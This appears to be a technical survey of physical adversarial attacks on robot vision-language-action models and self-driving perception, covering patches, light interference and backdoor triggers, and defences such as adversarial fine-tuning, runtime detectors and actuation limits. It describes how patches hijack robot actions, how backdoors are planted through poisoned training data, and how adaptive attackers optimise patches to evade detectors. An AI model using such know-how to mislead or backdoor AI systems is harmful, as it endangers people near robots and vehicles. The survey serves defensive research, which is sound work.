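# Runtime Detection and Containment of Physical Attacks on Robots and Self-Driving Vehicles

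## Physical attacks, and the points at which a robot or vehicle can catch them

In a physical attack on a robot or self-driving vehicle, someone without access to the machine's software changes the scene, or what a sensor physically receives, to make the machine behave wrongly. The change can be as simple as a printed sticker on a workbench or an altered road sign. Such attacks are possible because many of these machines rely on neural networks to interpret camera images. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have been able to compute patterns that make a network's output badly wrong, while a person looking at the same scene can still interpret it easily.

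Runtime detection means noticing such an attack while the machine is operating. Containment means limiting what the motors do if an attack gets through, whether or not it has been detected. Engineers add both around a trained model, and the route from camera to motor determines where they can do so.

### From camera image to motor command

Many general-purpose robots now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motion commands. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three components that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder converts each camera image into a list of numerical vectors, roughly one for each small tile of the image. A language model takes in those vectors, the written instruction ("put the carrot on the plate") and, in many systems, proprioception, the robot's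 measurement of its own joint positions, which does not depend on the cameras. An action decoder converts the language model's output into motion commands.

Some decoders produce the command as a string of tokens, much as a chatbot produces words. Others compute the numbers in a single pass, or use flow matching, which refines random noise into a command. OpenVLA, an openly released model with seven billion parameters and a frequent target in attack papers, uses tokens. At every step it outputs seven values for a robot arm: three changes of position, three of rotation, and whether the gripper is open or closed. Each position or rotation value is one of 256 evenly spaced levels. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, point out that neighbouring levels differ by only about 0.007, so an attack that shifts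 the output by one level hardly changes the motion. To do harm, an attack has to move the command a long way or nudge it in the same direction over many steps, and either gives a monitor something to detect.

The flow-matching models π0 and π0.5 produce a whole action chunk, meaning a short sequence of future commands predicted from one observation. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, set out the procedure. The model begins with a chunk of pure noise and updates it K times (ten times in their tests):

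$$A^{\tau + 1/K} = A^{\tau} + \frac{1}{K}\, v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

Here A is the chunk, τ runs from 0 to 1, o stands for the images, instruction and joint readings, and v is the correction the network has learned to apply. Every update uses o, so a corrupted image affects all ten, and an error in an early update carries through to the later ones. The robot then executes several commands from the chunk before it queries the model again, so one corrupted image can produce several bad commands in a row.

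A self-driving system does similar work and can be organised in two ways. In a modular system, perception finds and locates the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will move, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. In an end-to-end system, one network turns sensor data into a path or a steering command. The choice affects defence as well as performance, because perception in a modular system passes planning a list of objects that engineers can check against radar or the last second of driving. End-to-end systems and most VLAs produce fewer intermediate outputs that engineers can check in this way.

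### What the attacker can and cannot touch

The best-studied tool is the adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern of limited size that an attacker has optimised to mislead a vision model. The table compares it with the alternatives.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | A bounded area of some surface in view | The target model, or a similar one, to compute the pattern |
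| Textured object | The whole surface of an object, visible from many sides | A model to compute on, and the object's shape |
| Projected light | The appearance of a surface while the light is on | A line of sight to the surface |
| Laser interference | The light that reaches a camera or lidar directly | A line of sight to the sensor, and some knowledge of it |
| Misleading sign | Words or symbols that the model interprets | Sometimes nothing beyond the sign |
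| Backdoor trigger | An object or pattern in the scene | Earlier influence over the training data or the weights |

In every row, the attacker does not alter the running software. Tae and Lee assume a patch attacker who may study a copy of the model in advance, including its weights, but who controls only the pixels that the patch covers during the attack. The rest of the image, the instruction and the joint readings stay correct. Several families of defence depend on these correct inputs.

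A textured object stays in view from more angles than a flat patch. The attacker can also aim for something more specific than making the robot fail. *UniTexture* (2026) describes textures meant to let an attacker choose one component of the command, such as movement along a single axis, and drive it to a chosen value for the length of an action chunk. An attacker who uses projected light leaves nothing behind for an inspector to find.

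A backdoor trigger is a borderline case of a physical attack, because the attacker once had access to the machine's software through its training. The attacker corrupts some of the training data so that the finished model behaves normally until a particular object or pattern appears. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports a backdoor attack on VLAs with only 1% of the training data poisoned. A trigger can be an everyday object, which a check for strange textures may miss, so backdoor detectors tend to examine the model's internal signals instead.

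### How much damage researchers have shown

The evidence comes from three settings. In a digital test, researchers edit stored images and score the model's output on each one. In a simulated test, the model controls a virtual robot or car. In a real-world test, researchers place a physical object in front of a physical camera. Some tests combine these settings. For example, *MetAdv* (2025), a testing platform for driving systems, connects simulated scenes to physical vehicles. Tests also differ in whether they are closed-loop, meaning that the model's actions change what its cameras receive next. Simulations and tests on a real robot arm can be closed-loop, but scoring single images is not.

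Most of the figures for VLAs come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks such as picking up the bowl between a plate and a ramekin. It has four suites of ten tasks each: Spatial, which varies the layout; Object, which varies the items; Goal, which varies the aim; and Long, whose tasks each take several steps. Researchers run each task many times from set starting positions and report the task success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes its task.

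Wang and colleagues attacked OpenVLA in simulation with patches covering about 5% of the image. Without a patch, the models failed 23.5% of trials on average. A patch of random noise raised that to 28.3%, and the strongest optimised patch raised it to 100%, so covering part of the image explains little of the effect. They also report "physical" results, but these used patches computed from recordings of real robots and tested in the same simulator. Their only test on real hardware used one Universal Robots UR10e arm with one fixed webcam, over 100 trials of tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. The patch caused failure in about 43% of cases, counting only tasks that the arm completed without it.

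These patches did not transfer well to other models. On LLaRA, a different VLA, the best of them raised failure rates by 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on task difficulty. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addressed this limitation. A patch computed using only OpenVLA cut the LIBERO success rate of another model, OpenVLA-OFT, from 98.25% to 5.75%. A patch computed from real-robot recordings was weaker, leaving success at 40.25%, again in simulation. OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned descendant of OpenVLA, so this was an easier test of transfer than the phrase "unseen model" suggests. Versions fine-tuned separately on each suite averaged 43.5% success under attack, compared with 5.75% for the jointly trained version.

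Flow-matching models had seemed more robust, and an earlier benchmark had rated π0 as notably so. Tae and Lee attribute much of this apparent robustness to weak attacks. Their patch, which covered about 2% of the wrist camera's image, made π0 fail 99.8% of the LIBERO tasks it otherwise solved, compared with 3.7% for a random patch of the same size. On π0.5 they reached 99.3% with a patch of four times the area. They pasted the patch into the wrist image digitally and always in the same place, so they did not test it under glare, blur or changes of angle. Each patch was also much less effective on the other model. A patch made for π0 made π0.5 fail at most 8.9% of tasks, and one made for π0.5 made π0 fail 24.7%. Keeping a model's weights private therefore gives an operator some protection against this attack, though the results on OpenVLA's descendants suggest that it gives little when the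 model derives from a public one.

Much of the driving research tests object detectors on images. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, report mean average precision, a standard score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. On one large image collection, their patch lowered the average score across three detectors to 28.3%, compared with 54.2% for a plain grey patch. They also tested images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and printed patches in real scenes. For the real scenes, they show example pictures but give no measured success rate, and no vehicle drove in response to the pictures.

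Such scores can overstate the danger even in digital tests. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, noticed that precision also falls when a patch makes the detector split one pedestrian into several boxes or draw a box around only the upper body, though a car would still brake in either case. They therefore count an attack on an image as successful only if no detection box touches at least one of the pedestrians in it. By this measure, their own patch succeeded on up to 52% of images when transferred to new detectors and up to 54% when transferred to new datasets.

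An attack that gets past the detector may still have no effect on a complete driving system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) recounts earlier work in which attacks with misdetection rates above 70% could fail to change the car's behaviour when tracking, planning and control were also running. It also recounts a contrary result, in which patches on the road made automated lane centring steer the car out of its lane faster than a driver could react.

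Tests on moving vehicles are the natural way to settle this, but they are harder to find. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tested a full-scale autonomous vehicle in closed-loop driving and found that offline scores predicted its behaviour poorly. Some disturbances that had barely changed the offline scores caused driving failures, while others that had made them much worse had little visible effect. But the researchers used software to inject the disturbances into the live sensor data, so this was not a physical attack. *Beyond Crash* (2026) uses patches to lead a victim car to a destination of the attacker's choosing. Its tests include physical runs, but only indoors, on a small Donkey Car with a single camera. Neither study put a physical pattern in front of a full-size moving car, so the size of the real-world risk is more uncertain for vehicles than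 for robot arms, where the 43% result gives a starting point.

### One patch, from image to emergency stop

Suppose someone leaves a printed patch on the bench beside a robot arm, in view of its camera, and the arm has been told to put a carrot on a plate.

The patch first appears as a region of pixels, so a runtime detector can examine the image before the model issues any command. Such a detector runs while the machine operates and raises an alarm when it registers signs of an attack. Many optimised patches are garish and stand out, but Tae and Lee restricted one to shades of grey so that it blended into the dark gripper. With enough contrast, it still broke every task.

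Inside the model, the patch disturbs the vectors for the tiles it covers. The patches of Lu and colleagues work partly by drawing attention away from the relevant objects and towards themselves. Attention is the weighting that determines how much each part of the image influences each word of the instruction. A detector can measure such a shift in attention, but only if the operator has access to the model's internals, which a vendor may not grant.

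The robot can next compare the camera with its other sensors. The patch has altered what one camera receives, but the joint readings are still correct, and a depth sensor or a camera on the other side of the bench may be too. Disagreement between sources is evidence of trouble, though the comparison requires two sources that measure the same thing. Joint readings, for example, give the gripper's position but not the carrot's.

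Some VLAs write out a plan or a chain of reasoning before they act, and attackers can target that text as well. In other VLAs, the action chunk is the closest thing to a plan, and it can reveal an attack. In the trajectories that Tae and Lee examined, the patched robot closed its gripper after 3.8 control steps on average, while the unpatched robot closed it at about step 46, once it had reached the bowl. The patched arm then travelled about 40 centimetres with its gripper shut, and its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 centimetres. A simple rule linking gripper closure to distance from an object would flag that behaviour. An attack designed to produce smooth, plausible motion towards the wrong place would be harder to detect from the action chunk.

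Actuation gating means checking, altering or blocking a command after the model issues it and before the motors carry it out. Limits on speed, reach and force apply whatever caused the command, so making the patch subtler does not help the attacker evade them. These limits cannot distinguish lowering a carrot onto the plate from lowering it onto the bench, because both motions are well within bounds.

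The last point is the fallback, where the machine responds to an alarm by slowing down, stopping, switching to another controller or calling a person. Stopping suits a robot arm over a bench much better than a car in the fast lane, and some attacks aim only to make the robot stop.

The later a check runs on the path from image to command, the less time it leaves to react, but the less an attacker can influence it. A check on the image leaves the most time, but it examines input that the attacker has designed. A check on the command leaves only milliseconds and has little information about what the task requires, but an attacker can influence it only through the commanded motion.

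A defence can succeed at detection, recovery or containment without succeeding at all three. Detection succeeds if an alarm goes off. Recovery succeeds if the robot can do its job again, for instance because software has blanked out the patch and the model now produces sensible commands. Containment succeeds if the arm hits nothing and nobody, even if it drops what it was carrying. A fixed speed limit contains an attack without detecting it, while an alarm that triggers no response provides only detection. LIBERO's main metric, task success, is a reasonable measure of recovery but a poor measure of containment, because an arm that halts at the first alarm scores zero even if it has contained the attack.

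### How researchers score a detector

Attack results should be compared with care because their denominators differ. Wang and colleagues' 100% failure rate in simulation includes trials that OpenVLA would have failed without the patch. Their 43% on the real arm and Tae and Lee's 99.8% cover only tasks that the robot completes when not attacked. Cao and colleagues count images, and their test involved no driving task.

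The most common summary of a detector's performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector scores a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient because it can be computed without choosing an alarm threshold, but this also limits its use to an operator, who has to choose one. For example, a detector that scores 5% of clean frames above every attacked frame and the other 95% below has a high AUROC of 0.95, but any threshold that lets it catch an attack also makes it flag at least 5% of clean frames.

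The false-alarm rate is the share of unattacked frames, or of unattacked trials, that a detector flags, and the two rates can differ greatly. If a detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame and errors in different frames are independent, about 95% of unattacked trials lasting 300 frames would contain at least one false alarm. The true figure would be lower because consecutive frames resemble each other, which makes false alarms cluster, but a robot that stops at every flagged frame would still be close to useless.

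All of these numbers also depend on the attacker. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and optimises against it, for example by searching for a patch that misleads the model while keeping the detector's score low. A high AUROC against existing patches shows only that the detector recognises patches that were not designed to evade it. To test it against adaptive attackers, researchers have to rerun the attack with the detector included in the attacker's objective.

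## Why most published defences harden the model before it is deployed

Training-time hardening changes a model's weights before deployment so that attacks affect it less. A hardened model takes no longer than the original to produce a command. It does not detect attacks, so it raises no false alarms but also gives the operator no warning. If the hardening fails, the robot continues with the wrong motion until some other mechanism stops it.

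Most of the first defences against patch attacks on vision-language-action (VLA) models hardened the model before deployment. Whether most published defences do so depends on what counts as a defence, and the mix has changed during 2026.

### How adversarial fine-tuning works

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, published a patch attack together with a defence that reuses it. The attack requires access to the parts of the VLA that turn the image and the instruction into vectors, but not to the rest of the model. It searches for a pattern that moves the image vectors far from their usual values and disturbs how they match the words of the instruction. The defence, known as adversarial fine-tuning, trains the visual encoder to keep the image vectors where they were:

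1. Start with a copy of the original encoder and a patch of random noise.
2. Take a batch of recorded robot images and their instructions.
3. In an inner loop, adjust the patch so that it disrupts the vectors more.
4. Paste the patch into the images and update the encoder so that the patch disrupts them less.
5. Return to step 2 with the next batch. After every 1,000 batches, discard the patch and start again from noise.

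The encoder therefore trains on patches at every stage of their development, including the weak early ones. Without the restarts, it might learn to ignore one pattern and remain vulnerable to others.

Step 4 minimises this quantity, averaged over the training images v:

$$\alpha\,\lVert f(v)-f_0(v)\rVert^2+(1-\alpha)\,\lVert f(v\oplus\delta)-f_0(v)\rVert^2$$

Here f is the encoder in training, f₀ is the frozen original, and v⊕δ is the image with the patch δ pasted in. The first term penalises any difference between the two encoders' outputs on clean images. The second penalises any difference between f's output on the patched image and f₀'s output on the clean one. Xu and colleagues weight the two terms equally (α = 0.5). Because both terms train f to match the original encoder's output, f can replace f₀ in the VLA without retraining the language model or action decoder.

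Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the second term could harm the encoder's performance. During training, the patch sometimes covers an object that the task requires, and the encoder then learns to produce the vectors for that object even though it is hidden.

The defence was tested on OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator, with a patch covering about 5% of the image. Averaged over the four suites, the original model completed 74.7% of tasks without the patch and none with it. The hardened model completed about 73% without the patch and 34.2% with it, so hardening barely reduced normal performance, but the model still failed about two-thirds of tasks under attack. Its success rate under attack ranged from 60.6% on the Spatial suite to 8.8% on Long, whose longer tasks give the patch more chances to cause an error.

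Xu and colleagues also tested two patch attacks by Wang and colleagues that were not used in the fine-tuning. Task success rose from under 3% to 21.7% against one and 38.6% against the other, so some of the protection carried over. They do not state whether they recomputed any of the patches against the hardened encoder. If they did not, the patches were made for the model as it was before fine-tuning, and the results are optimistic. They tested the defence on only one VLA and did not use a real robot.

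### Other ways to harden a model

*VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports that this defence fails almost completely against a different patch, which draws the model's attention to itself when the model chooses an action. Under this attack, OpenVLA with the encoder of Xu and colleagues completed only 3.4% of simulated tasks. Yin and Zhang argue that keeping all the vectors roughly in place does too little to protect the few that matter, such as those for the gripper and the object it is reaching for.

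Their own method, attention-protective fine-tuning, uses two copies of the model. A frozen "teacher" receives four consecutive clean frames and a "student" receives the same frames with a patch. Training updates only the student's visual encoder, and it rewards agreement with the teacher in four respects:

- the vectors themselves
- where the model looks when choosing an action
- how the task-relevant parts of the image relate to one another
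- how the model's attention moves from frame to frame

Matching where the model looks contributes most. Without it, success under attack fell from 74.1% to 12.5%. Used alone, it gave 45.6% success under attack and reduced success on clean images by about 10 percentage points, so the other parts are necessary too.

The 74.1% success rate is the most impressive result among these methods, because Yin and Zhang recomputed the patch with full access to the hardened encoder. The same model completed 76.7% of tasks without a patch, so an attacker who knew the defence lowered success by less than three points. Under three patch attacks not used in training, the model completed between 74.3% and 75.3% of tasks.

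Yin and Zhang's comparison with earlier work appears to contain a copying error. They give twelve figures for the older defence against the three attacks that Xu and colleagues had already tested. Six match the original paper exactly, three are figures that the original paper gives for a different attack, and three match nothing in its table. This does not directly affect the results for the new method, but a result this strong would benefit from replication by another group.

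Yin and Zhang also ran 2,000 trials on a PiPER robot arm, covering five tasks such as opening a drawer and pouring liquid. The original model succeeded in 71.6% of trials without a patch and 23.0% with a printed one. With the patch, the older defence raised success to 40.6% and the new one to 67.4%. They did not test the hardened model on the arm without a patch, so the effect of hardening on the arm's normal performance is unknown. They also do not state whether they recomputed the printed patch for the hardened model, as they had in simulation.

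Attacks that interfere with the camera call for different training data. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Menace*, simulated six such attacks, including laser glare, projected light and ultrasound that makes the camera's stabiliser blur the picture. They trained four VLAs on clean data and then on a mixture in which 30% of the data contained one of these disturbances at a random strength. At medium strength, OpenVLA's average success rate across the six attacks rose from 27.7% to 50.9%, while its success rate without an attack fell by about three points. Its success rate rose from almost zero to 44.4% under ultrasound blur, but by less than three points, to 45.2%, under projected light.

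Lu, Chen and colleagues describe these disturbances as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's ordinary training data. However, the hardened models were trained on the same six disturbances used in the test, so the results do not show how they would perform against a new one. The robot trials, on a Franka Panda arm, covered only undefended models, but they give a reason to distrust the simulation. Under the strongest simulated light projection, undefended π0 still completed 91% of tasks, while on the real arm it completed one of ten trials. The tasks were different and ten trials are few, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A hardened model that does well in the simulator could also fail on hardware.

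*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses ordinary disturbances rather than optimised patches. It trains the model on corrupted instructions and then on corrupted images, making both gradually worse, and finishes with clean data to restore normal performance. Its benchmark has 28 types of disturbance, including image noise, blocked views and misleading text, some of which were kept out of training. On text disturbances, OpenVLA improved from 47.1% to 68.1% for types seen in training and from 44.9% to 55.8% for unseen types. On image disturbances, it improved from 47.0% to 51.3% for seen types and barely changed for unseen types (68.56% before, 68.63% after).

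A comparison in the same paper shows how heavily the protection depends on the training data. Under heavy image noise, OpenVLA completed 0.8% of tasks before this training, 1.0% after it, and 60.9% when trained instead with RobustVLA, a rival method that uses stronger noise. Xie and colleagues also tested two tasks on a real arm, with ten trials per setting. The hardened model usually did better under disturbance, but on one task without disturbance it succeeded in six trials, down from eight before hardening. With so few trials, a change of two in either direction could easily be chance.

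The table puts the four side by side, with failure rates converted to success rates.

| Defence | Disturbances used in training | OpenVLA's simulated success on these, before and after | Success on attacks or disturbances not used in training | Hardened model on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Patches | 0% → 34.2% | 21.7% and 38.6% on two patch attacks | No |
| Lu, Chen and colleagues | Six kinds of camera interference | 27.7% → 50.9% at medium strength | Not tested | No |
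| Xie and colleagues | Noise, blocked views, altered text | 47.0% → 51.3% on images | 68.6% on images, unchanged | Yes, ten trials per setting |
| Yin and Zhang | Patches | 0% → 74.1% | 74.3% to 75.3% on three patch attacks | Yes, 500 trials with a printed patch |

The methods in the table were tested against different attacks, so their success rates can't be used to rank them. The only good results on unfamiliar attacks come from patch defences tested on other patches. None of the four papers tested whether training on patches helps against a laser, or the reverse.

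### Counting the defences

In an April 2026 survey, Li and colleagues sort VLA defences by when they act. They list ten that act during training and about fifteen that act while the robot is running, so by their count most defences do not harden the model before deployment.

But most of these defences are meant to prevent accidents rather than attacks. SafeVLA, for example, trains a model to complete tasks while keeping its expected safety violations below a set limit. At runtime, REFLECT and FailSafe use a separate vision-language model to check the robot's progress and identify what has gone wrong. Li and colleagues do not describe any of the roughly 25 defences as tested against adversarial patches. BYOVLA comes closest to a patch defence, as it masks visual distractions before the model acts.

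The sorting is also approximate, because some defences are hard to classify. Li and colleagues class BYOVLA as a runtime method, while Xie and colleagues describe it as working during fine-tuning. Safe-Night VLA is on the training list because it teaches a robot to use thermal and depth images, but it also filters commands at runtime. RoboSafe is on the training list too, although its entry there describes "executable safety logic". Moving two or three of these to the other group would not change which group is larger.

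A narrower count covers twelve papers that propose or test defences against corrupted inputs or backdoors. Most came from four searches of the preprint server arXiv, three for particular hardening papers and one for runtime defences from 2026. The sample is small and favours recent runtime work, so it cannot give the true ratio of hardening to runtime defences.

Five of the twelve harden the model. These are the four in the table and *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026), which also trains the model to keep its attention in the right place. The other seven act at runtime:

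- *TrustVLA* (2026) and *TMT* (2026) look for backdoors.
- *Detect and Suppress* (2026) alters the model's internal signals when a patch disturbs them.
- *RECLAIM* (2026) finds and cleans suspicious parts of the image.
- *CertVLA* (2026) aims at a certified defence, meaning one with a proof that covers every attack within stated limits.
- *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compares the camera's view of the robot with its joint readings.
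- *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests whether a mismatch between a model's written plan and its actions reveals an attack.

The papers' dates suggest a shift from hardening the model to defending it at runtime. All three papers from before July 2026 harden the model, while seven of the nine since then work at runtime. The search for runtime defences covered all of 2026 but found only papers from July or later. This is only moderate evidence of a shift, because a search that ranked recent papers first would give the same pattern.

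*Detect and Suppress* supports the same account of the earlier period, dividing previous VLA defences into those that fine-tune the model and those that process the image before the model receives it. Its examples of image processing are standard JPEG compression and blurring, which gave limited protection against the patches in one earlier study. So before mid-2026, patch defences designed for VLAs seem to have mainly hardened the model.

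The evidence on hardening is better for simulation than for hardware. All four methods in the table have closed-loop results. Two also have results from a hardened model on a real robot, but only Yin and Zhang's include a printed patch. *RECLAIM*, a runtime defence, reports task success of 38.33% to 54.58% across four attacks without changing the model's weights, which is broadly similar to some of the hardening results. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* tested its monitors on altered text and digitally altered images, which is weaker evidence about physical attacks.

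The claim does not apply to older patch defences for image classifiers and object detectors. *Detect and Suppress* groups these into masking corrupted features inside the network, certified masking of the input, and locating and removing the patch, all of which can be done as an image arrives. The older methods that *CertVLA* cites include PatchCleanser, a certified defence for image classifiers; PatchZero, which detects the patch and blanks it out; and Jedi, which finds the patch using entropy, a measure of local randomness in the image. *CertVLA* also cites PatchGuard, which combines runtime defence with advance design. It masks suspicious features at runtime, but engineers must first choose a network in which each feature depends on only a small part of the image. Because these are only well-known examples, they do not establish which approach is more common in self-driving research.

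Until mid-2026, most published patch defences for vision-language-action models (VLAs) probably hardened the model before deployment. This is not true of VLA safety methods in general or of the well-known patch defences for image models, and it is becoming less true of patch defences for VLAs.

A count of papers cannot show how many monitors or hardened models operators use. A monitor that processes each image while a simulated arm moves is running at inference, but it is deployed only if someone relies on it in a working robot or vehicle.

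### Possible reasons for the imbalance

Four explanations are plausible, and the evidence for them differs.

**Benchmarks count a safe stop as a failure.** Xu and colleagues count any task that the robot does not finish within a set number of steps as a failure. In Yin and Zhang's robot trials, a trial counted as a success only if it needed no human intervention, so a robot that noticed the patch and called for help would have scored the same as one that dropped its load. False alarms also lower the score, since each unnecessary stop turns a likely success into a failure. Li and colleagues note that runtime guardrails can block valid actions and reduce normal task success.

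These rules may have led researchers towards hardening, but this is an inference, since none of the hardening papers gives them as a reason. The newer runtime papers are consistent with it. *RECLAIM* and *Detect and Suppress* both try to restore useful behaviour during the attack, which earns credit when defences are scored on task success. Li and colleagues describe newer benchmarks that also penalise safety violations during a task, and these would give a safe stop more credit.

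**Runtime checks take time.** The researchers themselves give this reason for hardening the model in advance. Yin and Zhang reject runtime cleaning of images as too slow for a robot with limited computing power, and present as a main advantage that their own method adds no delay. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* makes the same case. Li and colleagues warn that a slow defence can make the robot update its commands less often and so cause the collision it was meant to prevent. They estimate that monitors that consult a large vision-language model run about one check per second. At that rate, an arm moving at 30 centimetres per second would travel 30 centimetres between checks.

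The argument is strong against monitors of that sort and heavy image processing, but weaker against lightweight detectors. Yin and Zhang give no timings for any runtime defence. Li and colleagues cite one monitor, RC-NF, that produces a warning in under 100 milliseconds. *TrustVLA* limits the delay by running a basic check on every frame and a search that takes more computation only after that check raises an alarm. Robots that execute a whole action chunk between queries to the model may also have more time to check each new image. More measurements would help settle the matter, and the survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends that future studies of attacks through cameras and other sensors report defence latency.

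Researchers may favour hardening because attackers have broken earlier detectors, but the evidence only partly supports this explanation. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* warns that runtime image cleaning can create a false sense of security unless researchers test it against adaptive attackers. Yin and Zhang cite a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. Neither work says that its researchers chose hardening because earlier detectors had been broken.

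It would also be a poor reason to prefer hardening, which can fail in the same way. Xu and colleagues' encoder gave real protection against the patches in their own tests but almost none against the patch Yin and Zhang designed a year later.

**Researchers control the weights but not the fallback.** This explanation is the least documented of the four and rests on inference alone. Anyone can download OpenVLA, retrain its encoder and test the result in LIBERO, but a useful fallback depends on the particular machine and its surroundings. A research group cannot easily decide how a commercial car should pull over, or who should answer when it calls for help. The explanation is more convincing for cars than for robot arms, because *VLAGuard* and *Phantom Menace* came from laboratories that had arms and could have programmed them to stop.

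Access to a model's weights may also help explain the recent turn to runtime defences. Hardening requires permission to change the model, attacked training images and another round of testing before release. *RECLAIM* and *Detect and Suppress* both leave the weights unchanged, and *RECLAIM* lists the training samples and weight updates among the drawbacks of fine-tuning. An operator who buys a finished model from a vendor may have no choice but to use a runtime defence, although both methods still need access to the model's internal signals.

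## Detecting an attack in the camera image or inside the model

Some runtime detectors examine only the pixels of each camera image, so an operator can use them without access to the model. Others run the image through all or part of the model and examine the resulting signals. Most well-known methods come from research on image classifiers and object detectors, and each depends on an assumption about how an attack looks.

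### Busy textures and sharp edges

Optimised patches often resemble dense, multicoloured noise because the optimiser adjusts each pixel separately, with little pressure to keep neighbouring pixels alike. Two defences, Jedi and local gradients smoothing (LGS), exploit this noisiness.

Jedi looks for patches by measuring entropy, or local randomness, which is almost zero in clear sky and high in multicoloured noise. As *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) describes it, Jedi slides a small window across the image and keeps the areas whose entropy exceeds a threshold, which depends partly on the image itself and partly on statistics from clean images. It discards scattered areas, and a small neural network turns the rest into a mask with the likely outline of a patch. Jedi then covers that part of the image and passes the result to the model. Byrd Victorica and colleagues used Jedi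 as a detector by raising an alarm whenever covering the area changed the model's output.

LGS measures how sharply brightness changes between neighboring pixels. It dampens the pixels in the windows with the steepest changes, so a noisy patch loses much of its contrast. It processes every image this way and raises no alarm, although an operator could treat heavy dampening in one spot as a warning.

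Both methods rely on a patch being busier than its surroundings, so they can miss an attack that uses smooth shading, flat colour or an everyday object. A plain white square, which serves as the trigger in some backdoor attacks on VLAs, has almost no entropy inside it and sharp gradients only along its edges. Foliage, gravel and the print on a cereal box cause false alarms because they are busy but harmless. The methods can also miss shadows and projected images, which can have soft edges. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists several published attacks on road-sign recognition that use light or shadow.

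### Clusters of activity in the first layer

Any detector with one fixed threshold gives an attacker a single number to stay under. Byrd Victorica and colleagues designed SpaNN to avoid this by using twenty thresholds and examining how the picture changes between them:

1. Run the image through the first layer of the network and add up the outputs at each position, which gives a single map of activity.
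2. Mark every position whose activity is at least 0% of the map's maximum, then 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%. This produces twenty black-and-white maps.
3. In each map, group the marked positions that touch, and ignore groups that are too small.
4. For each map, record the number of groups, the average distance between points in a group, how much that distance varies between groups, and the number of marked positions.
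5. Pass the resulting 80 numbers to a small neural network, trained on clean and patched images, which outputs a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

A patch tends to produce a dense area of strong activity, which changes how the groups shrink and split as the threshold rises. The procedure does not depend on the number of patches.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested SpaNN on YOLOv2, an object detector, and ResNet-50, an image classifier. SpaNN distinguished attacked images from clean ones with at least 86.13% accuracy on YOLOv2 and 96.64% on ResNet-50, whether the attacker used one patch or several. Half of the test images were clean, so guessing would have scored 50%. Accuracy combines missed attacks with false alarms, so these figures do not give the false-alarm rate per frame that a robot operator would need.

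The two minimums count only attacks that changed the network's output. For attacks that failed, the minimums were only slightly lower, at 84.78% and 96.35%. Jedi scored close to chance on most of these, because covering a patch that had no effect rarely changes the output. Detecting failed attacks is useful on a robot because a patch that fails from one angle may work a second later as the camera moves.

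The object-detection test also shows how much a natural appearance can help an attacker. SpaNN's training used an ordinary optimised patch, while the test used a more natural-looking one made with an image-generating diffusion model. On one image collection, SpaNN scored 95.67% against the ordinary patch but 86.13% against the natural-looking one. Some of that drop may come from the patch being new to the detector rather than from its appearance. Jedi scored 65.15% against the natural-looking patch. That patch was not a strong attack, though, as the published percentages imply that it succeeded on only 66 of 288 images in a smaller collection of pedestrian photographs.

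When the researchers optimised patches to evade SpaNN, the patches lost their effect on the object detector faster than SpaNN's detection rate fell. However, SpaNN could miss an everyday object that triggers a backdoor, because the object can do so without causing unusual activity in the network's first layer. SpaNN would also need adapting for most VLAs, because it relies on the first layer of a convolutional network. OpenVLA's visual encoder, for example, uses transformers, which split the image into tiles at the start.

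### Simplifying the image, or comparing it with known ones

Feature squeezing runs the model twice, once on the original image and once on a simplified copy with fewer colour levels or some blur. If the two outputs differ by more than a set amount, it raises an alarm. The method assumes that an attack depends on fine detail, which simplification destroys, while the real content of the scene survives.

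Comparing outputs before and after removing fine detail is better suited to the faint, whole-image noise it was developed for than to printed patches, which attackers often optimise to survive blur, poor light and changes of angle. A smooth or natural-looking object can also survive, in which case the two outputs agree and the detector raises no alarm. *TrustVLA* gives some indirect evidence from its backdoor tests. Two backdoors still had 100% attack success after heavy JPEG compression, which also removes fine detail. The second run also takes time. *TMT* left two older detectors out of its robot experiments because they compare outputs across many altered copies of each image, which took longer than the robot's control loop allowed.

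Deep k-nearest neighbours, which makes no assumption about pixels, stores the internal features of many training images at several layers of the network. When a new image arrives, it finds the training images with the most similar features at each layer and checks whether their labels agree with the model's answer. If the model outputs "stop sign" but the nearest training images are mostly billboards, something is probably wrong.

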